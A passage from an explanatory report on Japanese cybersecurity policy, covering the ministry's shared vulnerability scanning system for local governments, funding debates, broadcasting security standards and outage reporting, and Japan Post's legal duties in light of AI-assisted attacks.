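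The ministry is also building a scanning system that every local government can use. It is an attack surface management tool, which examines, from an attacker's point of view, whatever an organisation exposes to the internet. It can find forgotten servers, known vulnerabilities and incorrect settings.

Officials explained the procedure at the July hearing, according to the minutes:

1. A local government applies to the ministry and J-LIS, then enters its internet domain names.
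2. The system scans its equipment every week and shows the results on a dashboard.
3. If the system finds an urgent vulnerability, the local government asks its maintenance company to repair it.
4. The local government reports when the repair is finished.

Prefectures would be able to see their municipalities' results and offer advice. The ministry would look for patterns across the country and exchange information with the NCO, which runs a similar system for central government. The ministry also planned a monthly report with lessons from other places, so that towns whose scans found no problems could learn from them too.

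These weekly scans are broader and shallower than the AI scans the ministry requested in November. They can find a town's old server on the internet, but they are less likely to find a mistake deep inside the program that handles its nursery applications. A town needs both, and the weekly scans are a sensible place to start because nobody will list a forgotten server for closer examination.

The central government set aside 450 million yen to build the system, or about 260,000 yen for each local government if all of them use it. Officials had heard that a similar service could cost a single local government around 10 million yen. Users will pay a fee for the running costs. The ministry planned a trial from October 2026 to January 2027 with groups of prefectures and their municipalities, and full operation in fiscal 2027 or slightly earlier.

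Local governments do not have to join the system. Rules that take effect in July 2027 require them to collect security information, and the ministry regards the system as one way to do so. A large city may want something more advanced. The towns that would benefit most are also the most likely to overlook the invitation, so the ministry may have to follow up with them.

A single database of weaknesses in town hall systems across Japan would also be an attractive target, because an intruder could use it to choose the easiest victims without scanning anything. J-LIS will need to give the database stronger protection than most of the systems listed in it have.

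### What local officials wanted in July

Officials from Yamaguchi Prefecture, the city of Ichinomiya and the small town of Mizumaki took part in the hearing. They were pleased with the shared system, and one participant doubted that local governments could keep defending themselves separately. Much of the discussion was about what happens after a scan.

One participant wanted money for repairs as well as for the user fee. The ministry's representatives replied that, according to the NCO, local governments did not have to fix everything and should start with the most critical cases. They promised to discuss with the ministry's finance officials whether grants could cover repairs.

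Another participant pointed out that setting priorities is difficult. A severity score is easy to look up, but a town also has to know whether attackers are already using the flaw or soon will, and that information is scattered among many organisations. If the NCO and the ministry sent every town a short ranked list, hundreds of employees would not have to do the same research.

A prefectural participant asked exactly what prefectures would have to do for municipalities, because a prefecture does not always know how well each town protects itself. The ministry hoped to settle this during the trial. Towns mainly asked for staff. The year before, a representative of towns and villages, who came from Saka in Hiroshima Prefecture, had told the ministry's experts that small towns find it very hard to recruit security staff.

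The national associations of governors and mayors do not appear to have published their own requests about the AI scans by early December. The hearing is therefore the best available guide to local officials' views, but it included only three of more than 1,700 local governments, too few to represent the rest.

### Should the state do it all?

The disagreement over responsibility became public on 13 November at the Local Public Finance Council, which advises the minister on local government finance. Its five members discussed the ministry's plans for 50 minutes. One asked whether the state should take charge of the measures for everyone, rather than contribute through grants while local governments had to carry them out.

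The ministry answered that it was "not realistic" for the state to do everything, because local governments have so many different systems. It said the state already provides LGWAN and the new scanning system centrally, and would continue to act where a uniform approach was desirable. Asked about mayors and governors, the ministry said it was urging them to secure the necessary money and staff.

The council member had good reasons for the question. Seven in ten local governments are short of staff, so asking each to hire from the same small pool of specialists will mostly raise the specialists' pay. The cost of the scanning system suggests that central purchasing is cheaper. Local governments' networks are also connected to each other and to the state's, so a village with weak security can endanger others. The working group noted that attackers target the weakest point.

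The ministry's objection is strongest for repairs. An official in Tokyo does not know that a town's old welfare program stops working after a certain update, or that the town cannot interrupt its website during a typhoon. Someone in the town has to decide when to patch and what to do if the patch fails. The central government is also short of specialists. If it took over all the work, one mistake could affect every town at once.

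Local autonomy is a weaker objection. Japan's constitution protects it, but the working group concluded that the state could set basic security rules because computer networks work in much the same way everywhere. Few residents would mind the state scanning their town's web server, since they elect a mayor to decide about things like schools and roads.

Many towns use the same suppliers, so the choice is also less stark than the council's exchange suggests. Suppose 60 towns use one company's online application system. If each ordered its own scan, they would pay 60 times to find much the same flaws. The company could instead scan and repair the shared program once, leaving each town to check only its own settings. The ministry's plan allows for this, since suppliers order the scans of systems they run. It would work better if the ministry listed widely used products and made sure somebody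 scanned each one.

#### The grants and what they leave out

The state supports local cybersecurity in several ways, including through the local allocation tax, which central government distributes so that poorer areas can provide standard services. From fiscal 2026, it allowed for about 100 billion yen of local cybersecurity costs in this tax. That is less than 60 million yen on average for each local government, and it has to cover the three-part networks, security clouds, equipment, audits and training, as well as newer items such as simulated attacks. Local governments are free to spend the money on other things, such as bridge repairs, and a few wealthy ones receive none.

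The state also helps local governments repay loans for systems that constantly monitor for unauthorised access. For example, a town that buys a system for 20 million yen can borrow 18 million and pay the other 2 million itself. The state then covers half the repayments through the allocation tax, so the town pays 11 million yen plus half the interest in total. The loans cover installing or upgrading systems, but not paying someone to respond to the alerts.

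The ministry requested 5.54 billion yen for its local cybersecurity programme for fiscal 2027. The programme's original budget for fiscal 2026 was 81 million yen, after 4.03 billion in the previous year's supplementary budget. The experts who reviewed the programme in June wanted the money in the regular budget where possible. Regular funding would suit the work better, because a town will have to scan again whenever it changes a system or a better model appears, and it can hardly hire a specialist with a grant that may not come next year.

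## Broadcasters and Japan Post

Regional television stations can be as short of money for security as town halls, and they have to pay for it from falling advertising income. NHK receives viewers' fees, and Japan Post Co. is a single national company, so Hayashi's May 2026 request meant something different for each of them.

According to the ministry's 2026 white paper, Hayashi passed the requests in the 18 May notice on to executives, including one to assign the necessary budget and staff. The white paper lists 11 participants, including NHK, the Japan Commercial Broadcasters Association and Japan Post. It also lists groups that Jiji Press had not named, such as the cable television industry's association and the national associations of city mayors and of towns and villages.

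### What an attack could interrupt

After an earthquake, many people in Japan turn on a television or radio to find out whether a tsunami is coming. Phones also receive warnings, but a broadcast can reach any number of people without congestion, and a battery radio works in a power cut. An attack that silenced a station would usually be a nuisance, but during a typhoon it could lead to deaths.

In the best-known case, attackers took the French international broadcaster TV5 Monde off the air for several hours in April 2015 and posted propaganda on its website and social media accounts. They posed as supporters of Islamic State, but French investigators later suspected Russian hackers. The attackers had entered the network well beforehand and damaged systems needed for transmission, so staff could not simply switch the programmes back on. This happened 11 years before Anthropic announced Claude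 Mythos Preview, but AI might give more people the skill to repeat it.

An intruder can also misuse a station without taking it off the air. The Michigan Association of Broadcasters' *FCC Urges Broadcasters to Follow Cybersecurity Best Practices* (2025) describes intrusions at American radio stations, including some in Houston and Richmond, Virginia. The intruders broadcast obscene material and misused the tone that introduces emergency alerts, and listeners who have heard a false alarm may hesitate to respond to a real one.

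An attack on the postal service would usually cause harm more slowly. Postal workers can deliver a bag of sorted letters without a computer, but sorting and addressing depend on central systems. If an attack halved the volume of mail Japan Post could handle for a week, three and a half days' mail would be waiting at the end of that week. With 10% spare capacity, Japan Post would need another five weeks to clear the backlog. The delay would matter more for parcels containing medicine or spare parts.

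Post offices also provide banking and insurance services on behalf of Japan Post's sister companies, and in some villages they are the only place to get these services in person. A data leak could also be serious, because a national delivery company holds a great many names and addresses, as the theft from Sagawa Express showed.

### Security rules for broadcasting equipment

The Broadcasting Act requires broadcasters to keep their equipment to the ministry's standards, so that damage, faults or mistakes do not seriously disrupt programmes. The standards have 13 headings, including spare equipment, earthquakes, lightning and (for satellites) cosmic rays. The ministry added cybersecurity in 2020 and more detailed measures in 2024, according to its *「ICTサイバーセキュリティ政策の中期重点方針」に基づく取組状況* (2025). Stations had protected themselves against cyberattacks before 2020, but no standard explicitly required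 them to.

According to the ministry's explanation of the 2020 change, playout equipment at the station assembles the programme, relay links carry it, and transmitters send it to viewers. The signal travels one way in specialised formats, and this main chain has no direct connection to outside networks. A station that isolates its playout equipment therefore also protects much of the equipment further down the chain.

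The weaker point is the separate network that engineers use to monitor and control the equipment. Some stations use lines from telecoms carriers for remote access, so that engineers don't have to drive up a mountain to restart a transmitter. An attacker who gets into such a line may also be able to monitor and control the equipment.

Some newer playout equipment also uses internet protocol (IP), the internet's standard way of sending data, which makes it cheaper and more flexible but less unusual to an attacker. An order of 17 April 2024 therefore set out stricter criteria for it:

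| Area | Conventional playout equipment | IP-based playout equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Outside networks | No connection in principle, and a firewall or similar protection if one is unavoidable | A firewall, with detection and blocking of intruders |
| Harmful software | Protection against infection during installation and maintenance | The same, with regular virus scans and a list of programs allowed to run |
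| Remote access | Private or encrypted lines, address restrictions or passwords | Similar controls, with timely patches for encrypted links and stronger login checks |
| Incidents | Written procedures for response and reporting | The same, with constant monitoring and backups of settings |

In both cases a station should cut remote connections when nobody is using them, or take other measures that the ministry accepts as equivalent.

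When Mythos appeared, broadcasters already had more detailed security rules than local governments did. Under standards that followed a 2023 amendment, a broadcaster must choose capable contractors, supervise them and be able to change or end their contracts if they do poor work. Cable systems with as few as 501 connections must also meet cybersecurity standards, because the ministry reasoned that attackers might target a system of any size.

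However, the standards are meant to keep programmes on the air. They do not cover a station's social media accounts, and they do little to prevent leaks of viewers' data, which was Hayashi's other concern. Internet-connected televisions can produce viewing records that someone might use to infer a person's politics or illnesses. The ministry has a separate privacy guideline for that information.

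The 2024 order is the latest revision of the cybersecurity criteria on the public record, and there is no sign of another after the May meeting. The ministry changed other broadcasting rules in 2026, but its summary of those changes concerns corporate governance and reports of serious financial trouble. The criteria may still be revised, because the unified standard adopted in July requires ministries to update their sectors' safety rules. One obvious candidate for revision is the word "timely" for patches, which could mean a day or a month.

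American regulators chose a narrower rule. Baich (2026) explains in *FCC Cybersecurity Reminder* that stations in the US emergency alert system had to introduce three kinds of technical protection by 29 September 2026. The rule covers alert equipment, links between studios and transmitters, and remotely managed signal equipment. One of its first requirements concerns default passwords. A small station can change a password in an afternoon and an inspector can check it quickly, so a similarly short list would suit Japan's poorer stations too.

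### When a station has to report an outage

A broadcaster must promptly tell the minister about a serious outage caused by its equipment, and send a detailed report within 30 days. Ministry slides from March 2026 give the thresholds:

| Service | Length of outage |
|---|---|
| Main transmitter for television or ordinary radio | 15 minutes |
| Main transmitter for community radio | 2 hours |
| Important relay station | 2 hours |
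| Main satellite channels | 15 minutes |
| Cable television | 2 hours, with at least 30,000 users affected |

Broadcasters report shorter outages once a year, though the ministry asks them to give early notice voluntarily. The thresholds suit transmitter failures better than intrusions, because an intruder who spends three months inside a station's network without interrupting a programme causes no outage to report. The 2025 law's reporting duty closes this gap for designated broadcasters, but probably not for most small stations.

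In fiscal 2024, terrestrial and satellite broadcasters had 263 outages, of which 29 were serious. The ministry attributes 39% to equipment failure, 19% to human error, 18% to third parties (including power cuts) and 15% to natural disasters. Its statistics have no category for cyberattacks, which could be counted under third parties or "other", so the figures cannot show whether attackers have taken any Japanese station off the air.

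Community radio stations accounted for 101 of the outages and 15 of the 29 serious ones. In July 2024 lightning cut the power at one community station late at night, and nobody knew until an employee noticed the silence the next morning. The station was off the air for more than eight hours. A station that can go off the air overnight without anyone there noticing has little chance of detecting a careful intruder.

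### NHK, regional stations and the cost of security

On 8 May 2026, the ministry announced the telecoms study group on cyberattacks and asked an advisory council how the broadcasting industry could survive. The ministry's *Consultation with the Information and Communications Council* (2026) describes falling television viewing, shrinking regional populations and declining advertising revenue. Local broadcasters' finances were deteriorating, and they were struggling to maintain their infrastructure. On 21 May, Hayashi asked broadcasters to assign more money and staff to security.

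Both requests were reasonable, but they are hard to meet together. NHK collects fees across the country and can spread the cost of a security team over all its stations. Japan also has 127 commercial companies in terrestrial television alone. Many of them serve a single region, and local advertisers will not pay them more for patching their servers.

Broadcasters must pay for security out of the same money as repairs to old equipment, and a manager who cannot afford to replace a transmitter will find it difficult to justify hiring a security specialist. The white paper's chapter on broadcasting describes small relay stations that cost a great deal for the few households they serve, and commercial AM radio transmitters that are often more than 50 years old. Some companies have suspended AM broadcasts since February 2024 under a special scheme.

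Constant monitoring is especially expensive for a small company. There are 168 hours in a week, so keeping one person on duty takes more than four full-time employees, and at least five to cover holidays and illness. A regional station can hardly hire five people to watch for intruders. If 20 stations shared a team of five, each would pay for a quarter of one employee.

Broadcasters already share some equipment for this reason. NHK funded a company in December 2024 to operate relay stations jointly, and a year later NHK and the commercial broadcasters agreed that the company would cover the smallest relay stations nationwide. Broadcasters could also share playout equipment, which Tokyo's main commercial stations expect to replace between about 2028 and 2030. A ministry panel concluded in 2022 that stations in the same network could share this equipment or use a cloud service, though they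 would have to pay more for cybersecurity.

Sharing makes good protection affordable but increases the damage if that protection fails. An attacker who takes one regional station off the air now leaves viewers with NHK and often several competitors, but breaking into a shared playout centre might silence a whole network. The panel wanted broadcasters to understand and control the risks themselves, even when a cloud company runs the equipment. A shared centre would therefore need a tested fallback, such as simple equipment at each station that can put a local newsreader on the air without the centre.

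The state could also help with the cost. It already subsidises spare transmitting equipment, emergency power and earthquake protection, but the white paper does not list cybersecurity among the programme's uses. Extending the programme to cybersecurity would be fair, since the public benefits from a warning whichever station broadcasts it. Spare equipment bought for disasters can also help after a cyberattack, unless it has the same vulnerability as the main equipment and connects to the same network.

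NHK could contribute expertise. The law already requires it to cooperate with commercial broadcasters in some matters, and it benefits if they remain a backup for its own service. But NHK now has more to defend, because a 2024 amendment made online distribution one of its compulsory tasks. It launched its new internet service in October 2025. Because anyone can reach that service online, it cannot rely on the isolation that protects a transmitter.

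The advisory council's first reports are due from around spring 2027. The ministry asked about infrastructure and NHK's role but did not name cybersecurity as a separate question. If the council leaves cybersecurity out, regional stations could receive a plan for cheaper shared equipment that does not cover the cost of protecting it.

### Japan Post's legal duties

Japan Post has no equivalent of the broadcasters' 13 technical headings in the published security rules. Its main duties come from the two laws on essential services. The Postal Act makes Japan Post Co. responsible for running the mail, so it is almost certainly the designated company in the postal sector.

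The screening under the Economic Security Promotion Act covers Japan Post's central system for delivery addresses. In its plan, Japan Post has to identify the supplier's directors, their nationalities and anyone who directly holds at least 5% of the supplier's votes. The Cabinet Office also lists precautions that officials look for, such as testing for vulnerabilities before installation and using a supplier that applies the latest patches. A company does not have to take every listed precaution and can describe an equivalent one instead.

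This screening is better suited to dealing with a dangerous supplier than with a new flaw in a system that has been running for years. The 2025 law helps with such flaws by requiring designated companies to register computers and report intrusions, but the companies had little time to prepare for the details. The law firm Miyake noted that in mid-August, six weeks before these duties began, the government was still consulting on its guidance, the report forms and which equipment to exempt.

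Under the unified standard, the ministry must also set safety rules for the postal sector, but it is not yet clear what they will require of Japan Post. Because one company dominates the sector, a separate body for sharing warnings would have almost no other members. Japan Post would learn more by exchanging information with parcel companies, which use similar systems and are targeted by similar thieves.

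### Little is known about the response

Much less public information is available about broadcasters and Japan Post than about telecoms companies and local governments. In its coverage of the May meeting, Jiji Press quotes NTT president Akira Shimada, who called for basic measures and the use of AI in defence, and Chiba governor Toshihito Kumagai, who wanted local leaders to take the initiative. It quotes nobody from NHK, the commercial broadcasters' association or Japan Post. The white paper, which the ministry completed only about six weeks after the meeting, records what Hayashi asked of these organisations but no measures they took in response.

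That is weak evidence about what they did. Companies seldom publish details of their defences, and all three may have acted or made statements that attracted little attention. The ministry was still in contact with both sectors in October, when it sent them the warning about the PHP vulnerability.

Telecoms companies explained their problems to expert panels, and local governments answered a survey that shows how many had scanned their systems. No comparable panel or survey on AI-assisted attacks is publicly known for broadcasting or the post. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a regional station has patched its remote connections since May, or whether Japan Post has practised delivering mail without its address system. The next outage statistics will not make this clear either, unless the ministry adds a category for cyberattacks.
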